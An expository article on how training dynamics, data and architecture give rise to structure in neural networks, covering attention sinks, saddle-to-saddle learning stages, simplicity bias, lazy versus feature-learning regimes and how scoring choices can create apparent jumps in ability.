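# Attributing Emergent Complexity in Neural Networks to Specific Mechanisms

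## Gradient descent, emergence and the question of what is responsible

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and the training procedure, which adjusts the weights. When researchers examine a trained network, they often find organised structure that nobody designed, such as units that respond to edges in images, or parts of a language model that copy a word from earlier in a text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Attributing a structure means saying what in the network, the data or the training procedure is responsible for it.

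### How training changes a network

Training starts from a measure of error, the loss, which is a single number that falls as the network's outputs improve. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

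Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

A network with one weight $w$ predicts $wx$ from an input $x$. Suppose $w = 1$, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6. The prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is $2(wx - 6)x = -16$, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the new weight is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A learning rate of 0.3 would have overshot, raising the weight to 5.8 and the loss to above 31.

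Real training applies the same rule to millions or billions of weights at once. Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computing power, so each step uses a small random sample, or batch, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Most language models use a variant such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. As an example of the scale, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small models of about 60 million weights for 20,000 steps, with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch.

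A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, including the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights. Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments in training, so they can later see when a structure appeared.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer holds an attention module and a feed-forward block (often abbreviated to MLP). Each of these reads the current vectors, computes an update and adds it back. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it equals

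$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector and the other terms are the updates. Because the total is a sum, researchers can split it into contributions from individual parts, though normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors along the way, make the split approximate.

The feed-forward block treats each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, through several heads that work in parallel. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. It scores the query at position $i$ against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

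$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights. Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so a head has no way of attending to nothing. At the end of the stack, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

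### Simple rules and weak emergence

None of this reveals what a trained network will contain, even though the whole procedure is public. Cellular automata are much simpler, but they can also be hard to predict from their rules. In the best known, John Conway's Game of Life, each square of an endless grid is alive or dead. A living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, and a row of three flips between horizontal and vertical forever. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads outwards and throws off smaller moving patterns. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, which an observer could not tell just by reading the rule.

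The philosopher Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, uses the R pentomino to illustrate his definition of weak emergence. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts but can be derived only by simulating their interactions step by step. The parts and the rule completely determine the outcome, but there is no shortcut to deriving it. By contrast, nothing emerges under a rule that makes every cell alive at the next moment, because anyone can state the grid's whole future without simulating it.

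Small changes to the rule have large effects. If survival requires exactly three living neighbours, every starting pattern Bedau describes soon collapses into a few still or blinking remnants. If birth and survival both require exactly two, a chaotic mass spreads from almost any start. After watching a few runs, an observer can predict the general character of the next one, but still has to run it to learn which remnants survive. Training is similarly predictable only in part. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training, that researchers can predict a model's final loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget, but rarely predict much else about it before training.

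Bedau defines weak emergence by which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, which rules out the common use of "emergent" for whatever is surprising. If someone discovered a short cut that derived a property without simulation, that property would never have been weakly emergent. Even an ideal calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the process to derive a weakly emergent property. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) disputes this last claim. Its formal analysis concludes that the need to simulate depends on the observer's knowledge if the observer may use any formal theory. For neural networks, it is safer to claim a weaker grade of emergence that Bedau also allows, in which a derivation without simulation may exist but people have to run the process in practice. Nobody has proved that trained networks have no short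 cuts, and mathematicians have found them for some simplified networks.

The literature on language models mostly uses "emergence" differently. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common definition counts an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In a standard example, three-digit addition, accuracy was 1 per cent in a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite these figures in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, but argue that a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluid dynamics emerges from the motion of molecules without a jump, because a few bulk quantities are enough to predict what the fluid will do. The three authors identify emergence by a new, compressed description that still predicts the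 system's behaviour. Whether a jump in a score reflects a jump inside the network is a separate question of measurement.

Krakauer and colleagues also point to a limit of the comparison with cellular automata. In physics and chemistry, complex patterns arise from simple parts following simple rules. A language model is trained on a vast body of text that is already structured, so some of the order in the finished network may have been in the data. The one-line update rule is therefore only part of the micro-level explanation.

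The demand for a compressed description matters because simulation alone explains little. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* argues that a full simulation may predict a phenomenon without telling us how to understand it. Repeating a training run with the same seed and the same hardware behaviour would reproduce the network, including its structure, without showing what was responsible for that structure.

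### Four questions about responsibility

"What is responsible for this structure?" can mean at least four things:

- Which components produce the behaviour now?
- What made those components form?
- Which training data do they depend on?
- Which feature of the training procedure mattered, for example the loss or the learning rate?

An explanation of a network's behaviour can describe model mechanisms, which are the parts and operations of the trained network that produce the behaviour. It can also describe training causes, which are the features of the data, architecture, initial weights, loss or optimiser that made a structure form. Biderman and colleagues complain that most work on network internals describes the computations a model performs but not why they developed. Researchers disagree about how much this omission weakens the description.

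Attention sinks are a case where the answers can differ widely. In many language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token, across positions, was more than 0.3, and found sinks in about 92 per cent of the heads in LLaMA2-7B.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the sequence component by component in the Llama and Qwen families. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer writes very large values, the spike, into a few coordinates of the sink token's vector. Later blocks add far smaller numbers, so the spike persists until a block near the end cancels it. In between, normalisation turns the spiked vector into a nearly constant one, which attention heads can use as a fixed target. Gu and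 colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. They also found that its value is small, so this attention contributes little to the output.

Sun and colleagues also changed the normalisation design, and could suppress the early feed-forward block's spikes while the sinks remained. So although the block is part of the mechanism in Llama 2, it isn't responsible for sinks in general.

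To find out what makes attention sinks form, Gu and colleagues retrained their small models with one thing changed each time. The table gives the share of heads with a sink on the first token.

| Change to the training run | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.1) | 18.2% |
| Sigmoid attention, weights free of any fixed total | 0.4% |
| Sigmoid attention, weights rescaled to add up to one | 30.2% |
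| Random token in first position | 27.0% |
| Random tokens in first and second positions | 2.0% (14.1% on the second token) |
| No weight decay | 15.2% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.1% |
| Weight decay 5.0 | 0.01% |

The two sigmoid rows point to an architectural cause. When sigmoid replaces softmax, the sinks remain if the attention weights must still add up to one, and nearly disappear if that constraint is removed. The loss hardly changes. The team rescaled the unconstrained model's weights afterwards, only to apply the same measure. A natural explanation is that the constraint forces a head to put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing useful to contribute, and a token with little information is a harmless place to put it.

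Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a version of this for an artificial task. The model must output the average of the preceding content tokens when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with small enough error must, with high probability, put almost all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. The model needs the values of ordinary tokens at the trigger, so they cannot all be zero, and only the empty first token can safely receive the attention at other positions. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) offers a rival account, in which gradient descent through a softmax tends to concentrate the attention weights by itself. The sigmoid experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because it removes both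 the constraint and the softmax dynamics.

Attention sinks also depend on the training data and procedure. Sinks disappeared when Gu and colleagues cut the training data far enough below 5 billion tokens while keeping the number of steps unchanged. The data also affects where a sink sits, as the rows with random tokens show, and the sink moved to the second or third position when a constant token was placed there. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points to the Adam optimiser, which favours particular coordinates and so encourages the spikes that accompany sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the loss has a strong effect. An eight-layer model trained to predict at every position gave the first token 31.6 per cent of its attention, compared with 4.9 per cent when the loss covered only the position of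 the final answer and the data and seeds were the same.

### Necessary, sufficient and rate-changing causes

Each of these claims compares what happened with an alternative, and is only as definite as that alternative. "Softmax causes sinks" is true if the alternative is sigmoid attention whose weights can have any total, but false if the total is fixed. Ran-Milo's theorem has the same form. Sinks are unavoidable for softmax models on the trigger task, while a model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve it perfectly with no attention on the first token.

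A factor is necessary for a structure, relative to a stated alternative, if replacing it with that alternative, and changing nothing else, prevents the structure from forming. A factor is sufficient in a given setting if adding it there produces the structure. A rate-changing factor affects how soon or how quickly the structure forms, but the structure forms with or without it.

By these definitions, the fixed total was necessary for sinks among the standard softmax and sigmoid designs that Gu and colleagues compared. It is not sufficient, since the model with the answer-only loss kept its softmax and had hardly any sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes another case, in which Pythia-410M was trained with softmax but a gate that scales down the output of attention suppressed sinks. Few factors are sufficient alone, because architecture, data and optimiser act together.

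Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, is not necessary, since sinks form without it. Moderate weight decay makes them more common, a difference of degree that none of the three terms quite captures. The learning rate is closer to a rate-changing cause. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in the default run. With a lower learning rate, they appeared later but also stayed weaker even after extra steps, so the change affected more than timing. The same intervention can even act as a different kind of cause in different networks, as happened with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying.

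The same vocabulary applies to the components of a finished network, which is compared with a copy that lacks one of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this comparison reveals little about training. Removing a component from the final model can show that the behaviour needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the component's formation caused the ability to develop, because there is no second training run to compare.

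Claims about data need the same care. Biderman and colleagues distinguish an example's average effect across training runs with reshuffled data from its effect on one particular model in the run that produced it. Papers often confuse the two, which can differ because examples seen late in training tend to have more influence.

Averaging over random seeds treats differences between runs as noise, which is a choice about what needs explaining. In the eight-layer experiment, the average of 31.6 per cent came from three seeds at 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent. The loss over every position made a strong sink likely, but one of the three runs produced only a weak one.

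## How gradient descent builds structure in stages

In Gu and colleagues' default run, attention sinks formed within a short stretch of training, although the same rule updated the weights throughout. Sudden changes like this are easiest to understand in a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same linear function, but the deep network's training is nonlinear because the gradient for each matrix depends on the others. In simple cases, mathematicians can exactly solve the equations that describe this training.

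### Learning two patterns in turn

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solve the case of two matrices in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They use singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its singular value $s$ measures the strength of the link. In one of their examples, a network learns seven features of four items. All four items share one feature, each of two pairs shares another, and every item has one feature of its own. The strongest pattern captures what all four items share, the next separates the two pairs, and the two weakest separate the items within each pair. The strengths are in the ratio of about 2.6 to 1.7 to 1 to 1.

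For a single pattern, let $c$ be how strongly the first layer carries it and $d$ how strongly the second layer does. The network's learned strength is the product $a = cd$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - cd)^2$. If the steps are small, they approximate a continuous process called gradient flow, in which time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

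If the two layers start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (c^2 + d^2)(s - a) = 2a(s - a)$$

The factor $s - a$ is the remaining error. The factor $a$ is there because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so a pattern that the network barely represents receives almost no gradient. From a small start $a_0$, the learned strength therefore grows exponentially, at first invisibly, and levels off as it approaches $s$:

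$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/a_0}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

Here $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern's strength. Suppose the data contains two patterns, with strengths 4 and 1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.001. The strong pattern reaches its halfway point at $\ln(3999)/8 \approx 1.04$ and the weak one at $\ln(999)/2 \approx 3.45$. With a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to about steps 104 and 345.

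| Time | Learned strength, $s = 4$ | Learned strength, $s = 1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3.0 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4.0 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5.0 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss falls by less than 3 per cent in the first half unit of time and by 94 per cent in the next whole unit. It then almost stops falling until the weak pattern has grown large enough to affect it. A smaller starting strength makes the plateaus longer. If both patterns start at one millionth, the halfway points move to 1.90 and 6.91, but each transition takes as long as before. Saxe and colleagues show that the transition's share of the total training time approaches zero as the starting strength approaches zero.

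A network with a single matrix has no such stages. Its learned strength $b$ obeys $db/dt = s - b$, without the extra factor, so every pattern that starts from zero is half learned at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however strong it is. The two networks can represent the same functions if the hidden layer is wide enough, so the second layer is a necessary cause of the stages when compared with the single-matrix network. Adding more layers slows learning modestly but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

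The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the layers start small and balanced, and that the patterns do not interfere with one another. Real training starts from weights that point in random directions. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) keeps the assumption about inputs but starts one layer at random and the other at zero. When the initial weights are very small, they first turn towards the patterns in the data while the loss stays on a plateau, a phase known as silent alignment. The learned strengths grow only later, starting with the strongest.

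### From saddle to saddle

Each plateau in the example lies near a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. At one saddle the network has learned neither pattern, and at the other it has learned only the strong one. The single-pattern loss has a saddle at $c = d = 0$, where the loss falls if both weights rise together but increases if one rises while the other falls.

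Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this picture to many kinds of network. They consider any layer that adds up the contributions of $H$ units of the same kind:

$$f(x) = g_{\text{out}}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{H} \phi(g_{\text{in}}(x);\, u_i)\, v_i\right)$$

A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head. Unit $i$ has incoming weights $u_i$ and outgoing weights $v_i$, and $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ represent the network's computations before and after the layer.

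Their argument begins with a network of one unit that has reached the best solution it can, so its gradient is zero. Suppose we add a second unit with the same incoming weights and give it 30 per cent of the outgoing weight, leaving 70 per cent with the original. The wider network computes the same function. Each of its gradients is equal to an old one or 0.3 or 0.7 times as large, so they are all zero too. Every solution at which a narrow network would stop is therefore embedded in every wider network of the same design. It is usually a saddle there, because changing the extra unit's weights could reduce the error further. Copying a unit works for any network, but some networks also allow other constructions. A unit with zero weights can be added wherever such a unit outputs nothing. In networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the new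 unit can be a rescaled copy. In linear networks it can be any combination of the existing units. The saddles that training approached in the team's simulations came from these additional constructions, not from exact copying.

The saddles are connected by invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. If a unit outputs zero when its weights are zero, then weights that start at zero stay there. Two ReLU neurons whose weights are proportional also keep them proportional. On such a manifold, a network with a hundred units may behave exactly like a network with one or two.

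These two facts make staged learning possible. Near a saddle where the network acts as if it had $h$ units, a small disturbance can bring one more into effect. The weights then move along the manifold for $h + 1$ effective units until they approach the best solution there, which is the next saddle. The loss plateaus during the slow escape and drops as the weights move to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues trained six small two-layer architectures from small starting weights on tasks that needed two units, and all six paused at a one-unit solution on the way.

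This gives a definite meaning to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. A function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. For a linear network, a simple function is a low-rank matrix, which combines few patterns. For a ReLU network, it is a function with few kinks, the places where its slope changes. For convolutional and attention networks, it is a function that needs few kernels or few heads. Simplicity in this sense depends on the architecture, since a function that one attention head can compute might take many ReLU neurons.

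### Stages from the data and stages from the starting weights

Manifolds and saddles exist regardless of the data, but randomly initialized weights do not lie exactly on a manifold. Zhang and colleagues find that the weights move close to one for different reasons in different architectures.

In a two-layer linear network, the stages come from the data. While the weights are near zero, they grow along each pattern in the data in proportion to $e^{s_k t}$, where the singular value $s_k$ is the pattern's strength. If the weights start at size $\epsilon$, then by the time those along the strongest pattern have reached ordinary size, those along the second strongest have only reached about $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest singular values. For strengths of 4 and 1 and a starting size of 0.001, that is about 0.006, so the network has in effect learned a single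 pattern. If the second strength were 90 per cent of the first, the figure would be about 0.5 and the stages would overlap. All the units turn towards the same pattern, so every unit takes part in every stage.

Other networks are quadratic in each unit's incoming weights. One is linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax, in which a head multiplies its key weights by its query weights. The simplest equation of this type is $dv/dt = v^2$, with the solution

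$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}$$

If two units grow quadratically from 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at $t = 499$, when the second has only doubled to 0.002. Under the exponential growth of the linear case, both would have grown 500-fold by the time the first reached 1, and the second would still be half its size. Quadratic growth thus turns a small initial advantage into a nearly complete one. As a result, the heads grow one at a time, while those that have not yet grown stay close to zero. The seed sets the random starting weights, which determine which head grows first.

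The loss curves may look alike in the two cases, but the explanations lead to different predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested the first two in the table on linear networks and linear attention, using data with three patterns whose strengths they controlled.

| | Two-layer linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect, once there are enough for every pattern | Shorter plateaus |
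| Patterns of equal strength | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus become shorter but do not disappear |
| Where a new stage is stored | Spread across the units | Concentrated in one head |

Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest starting values then lie closer together. The second row is the clearest test, because making the patterns equally strong removes the cause of the later stages in the linear network but leaves the differences between heads in place. In linear attention, initialisation causes the separation into stages, but the data still affects how long the plateaus last. The last row matters when locating a behaviour by removing components, because a pattern spread over all units has no single location.

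Data-induced stages also appear with real images. The same team trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. In the linear network, the singular value that governs the second plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which are harder to tell apart, and the plateau was correspondingly longer for 3 and 5. Each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first layer's weights.

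Only part of this account has been proved. The embedding of narrow solutions and the existence of the manifolds are theorems, and they cover deep networks built from layers of this form. The separation between patterns is a theorem about an approximation that holds near zero, and the separation between units rests on a derivation of the same kind. The claim that training then continues from one saddle to the next rests on a heuristic argument, supported by simulations. Mathematicians have proved the full sequence only for diagonal linear networks, a still simpler design, in the limit as the starting weights go to zero. Predicting which saddle comes next is an open problem even for ordinary linear networks. The extensions to ReLU and deeper networks are conjectures.

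Networks with the tanh activation function are also a known exception to the theory. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so these networks begin by learning a single pattern, as linear networks do. But proportional weights don't form an invariant manifold for tanh, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle, and the theory doesn't predict what happens after the first drop in loss.

### Low-order statistics before higher-order ones

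A separate line of research describes the order in which networks learn statistical features of the data. According to Biderman and colleagues, *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) showed that classifiers first use differences between the average inputs of each class. They then use covariances, which describe how pairs of input values vary together, and only later relationships among three or more values.

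Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a network to remove noise from small greyscale photographs. During training, they tested it on real photographs and on artificial "clones", which were random images with the same averages and covariances as the photographs but no other structure. For about the first 1,000 steps the network did equally well on both, so it could not yet have been using any structure found only in the real photographs. After that it did better on the real ones. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) finds the same order by splitting images into waves. Networks first learn to use the amplitudes of the waves, which for image patches determine the pairwise correlations, and then the phases, which carry the higher-order correlations.

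Bardone and colleagues also prove a version of this for a denoiser with a single vector of weights. Its inputs have $d$ dimensions and look random except in two special directions, one that shows up in the covariance and one that shows up only in the fourth-order statistics. Let $\alpha$ be the overlap between the weights and a special direction, which starts at only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each step increases $\alpha$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the order of the statistic, so the increase is proportional to $\alpha$ for the covariance direction and to $\alpha^3$ for the fourth-order direction. With 100 dimensions, $\alpha$ starts at about 0.1 and $\alpha^3$ at about 0.001. The number of examples needed grows roughly in line with $d$ for the covariance direction and at least as fast as $d^3$ for the fourth-order direction.

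This result has an exception when the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated. Learning the simple statistic then helps the network find the complicated one, which also needs only a number of examples proportional to $d$. An early stage can therefore help cause a later one.

For language, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models form a subnetwork for bigrams, pairs of adjacent tokens, early in training. But they warn that the real bias may be towards the most frequent patterns in the data rather than simple ones, and that common patterns in nature happen to have simple statistics. The linear theory cannot distinguish these explanations, because a pattern's strength $s$ is an average over the training examples and therefore increases with the pattern's frequency. An experiment that made a complicated pattern frequent and a simple one rare would separate them.

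Another explanation, which does not depend on training dynamics, is that simple solutions occupy a larger volume of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end in one. The local learning coefficient measures a related property of the region around a solution. Zhang and colleagues treat their account as a complement to this explanation, since volume alone does not explain why a network passes through simpler solutions before reaching its final one. Simpler solutions are not always better; they mention image classifiers that rely on texture when shape would generalise better.

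### The race between neurons

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) follows individual neurons in ReLU networks that have one hidden layer and sort inputs into two classes. When the initial weights are small, training goes through three overlapping processes. The first is alignment, in which the neurons' weights turn towards directions that are useful for the task. A ReLU neuron responds to only some of the examples, and the average of those examples, weighted by class and current error, sets its target direction. Neurons that begin with similar directions come to respond to the same examples and so share a target.

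The second process, unlocking, is the growth of a neuron's weights once they point roughly the right way. Pinson derives that the product of the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows as

$$a(t) \sim e^{\lambda \|\gamma\| \cos(\delta)\, t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ the vector that defines the target direction and $\delta$ the remaining angle to it. If two neurons have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, then by the time $\lambda \|\gamma\| t$ reaches 10, the first has gained a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, over the second.

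Growth is a race because $\gamma$ depends on the network's errors. The neurons that grow first correct most of the errors in their group's examples. This shrinks the gradient for every other neuron in the group, so the slower ones stay small. Pinson uses this to explain "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can match the full network when trained alone from their original starting weights. In this account, the winning neurons are those that started closest to a useful direction.

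Pinson tested the idea with 250 neurons and 200 greyscale photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. A neuron's angle to its target at the start of training largely predicted its final size. The angle at step 500, before the loss had dropped, predicted it very well. After training, Pinson merged neurons that pointed the same way, which reduced the network to 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1 per cent.

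The prediction can't be perfect, partly because some groups of neurons compete more slowly than others, so removing all the small neurons early may discard a slow group that the network will need later. Target directions also change once the loss begins to fall, which can favour neurons that started badly. The evidence is a correlation, but turning a losing neuron towards its target before training and then rerunning the training would test the claim directly. Attention heads may compete in a similar way, but establishing this would also require an intervention during training.

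In these ReLU networks, the causes that Zhang and colleagues separate act together. The data determines which directions are worth learning, and the starting weights determine which neurons learn them. A second seed could produce the same learned directions in different neurons, but that would not be a different mechanism.

### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Pinson's clearest results come from unusually small starting weights. With a more conventional standard deviation of 0.01, the initial plateau disappeared and merging neurons noticeably affected the loss, although the starting angles still correlated with final size. With ten times as many photographs, the exponential growth was again harder to see. Zhang and colleagues' digit experiments also used very small starting weights, with a standard deviation of one millionth.

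The size of the starting weights matters so much because networks can train in two very different ways. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a network of 200 ReLU neurons trained to imitate a network of three. When its output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights grow considerably and cluster around the three directions used by the smaller network. When the output is multiplied by 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move. Tiny changes in the weights now produce large changes in the output, so the network fits the data before its neurons have to reorganise.

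Researchers call the second regime lazy and the first rich, or feature-learning. A lazy network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0)$$

In lazy training, the network in effect combines features that the random start provided. It may learn some components of the task faster than others, but it doesn't pass near saddles or pause at plateaus. In very wide networks, the regime can depend on how the designer scales the last layer. Dividing by the square root of the width gives lazy training, while dividing by the width allows features to form. A late change from lazy to feature-learning training is one proposed explanation of delayed generalisation.

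The regime is therefore a basic training cause, since it determines whether the hidden layers acquire new structure at all. The loss curve alone is not enough to identify the regime. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights already close to a manifold with the right number of effective units. The loss fell exponentially without a plateau, as in lazy training, yet the network reached the low-rank solution typical of feature learning. When they started near a manifold with too few units, the loss first fell exponentially and then went through plateaus.

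### Large steps, noisy batches and full-size models

Almost all of these derivations replace gradient descent's separate steps with a continuous flow, which is accurate only if the steps are small enough. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. In the example with $s = 4$, the largest curvature rises from 4 near the start to 8 at the balanced solution $c = d = 2$. A learning rate of 0.01 is therefore safe, but any rate above 0.25 makes that solution unstable.

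Practical networks often train at this limit. Simon and colleagues review experiments in which the largest curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it, a regime called the edge of stability. The weights oscillate in the steepest directions while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. Plain gradient flow does not capture this behaviour, but a modified flow that penalises curvature closely matches the measured path for several optimisers, at least when every step uses all the data. In this regime the learning rate changes the path of training as well as its speed, so using a result derived for small steps to explain a structure that formed under large ones may identify the wrong cause.

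Random batches are a second departure. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that batch noise does not change the order of the stages. A six-layer network learned five patterns from strongest to weakest with and without the noise, but took longer with it, so noise is a rate-changing cause in that setting. Their equations assume aligned patterns and balanced layers, though the experiments agreed qualitatively when neither held exactly. The predicted timing was less accurate. In one comparison, a simulation of the continuous model took 30 units of time to learn all the patterns, while actual stochastic gradient descent took 200.

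Noise may have a larger effect in other networks. Corlouer and colleagues cite work in which noise pulls weights towards zero and makes neurons redundant. They also cite work on diagonal linear networks in which noise leads to solutions with fewer active weights than gradient flow finds. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) suggests why such results can differ. It derives a critical learning-rate scale that depends on the batch size. Stochastic gradient descent behaves like gradient flow well below that scale, but at that scale random jumps make the two diverge.

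Full-size transformers are furthest from the theory. They usually train with Adam, whose steps do not follow plain gradient flow, and their attention uses softmax. A softmax head with zero key and query weights still outputs the average of its inputs, so the argument about heads that output nothing until their stage begins does not carry over directly. It is also unclear which layers of a deep model would add new units at each stage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks with skip connections, which let information bypass a layer as the residual stream does, may add whole layers instead. In their four-layer linear networks, skip connections sped up learning because the bypassed layers could stay near zero.

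The loss of a large model tends to fall smoothly, but this does not rule out stages inside the network. Martin and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason. They let the size of the network and the number of patterns grow together, so that the patterns' strengths form a continuous range. By time $r \ln(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ sets the size of the starting weights, the network has learned the patterns stronger than $1/(2r)$, if it is wide enough to hold them. That threshold falls steadily, so the separate drops in loss merge into a smooth curve even though each pattern still has its own moment of rapid growth. Researchers who want to find the stages therefore have to measure something other than the loss.

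## Detecting when new structure forms, and where

The total loss can hide stages of learning, and a badly chosen score can show a jump where a network changed gradually. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities of large language models were missing from smaller ones and appeared suddenly above a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring had created the apparent jumps.

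### Scores that create jumps

Suppose a task has ten-token answers, and a model gets credit only if all ten tokens are right. If each token has the same independent chance $p$ of being right, the model's score is $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
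| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 2 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24. The jump in three-digit addition described earlier may have a similar explanation. If every answer had three tokens, the scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to per-token accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. On a logarithmic scale of model size, per-token accuracy would then rise no faster at the end than at the beginning.

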